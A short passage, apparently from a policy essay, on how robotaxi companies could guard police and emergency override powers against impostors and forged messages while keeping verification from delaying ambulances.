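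Both powers need protection against impostors. A thief posing as a police officer could take a car with a passenger inside, and a forged message could clear a district of robotaxis. Companies can check an officer's identity by phone, but each check can delay an ambulance. To limit the delay, companies could let anyone in uniform have the car moved a short distance while staff watch through its cameras, and require proof of identity only before letting that person drive.
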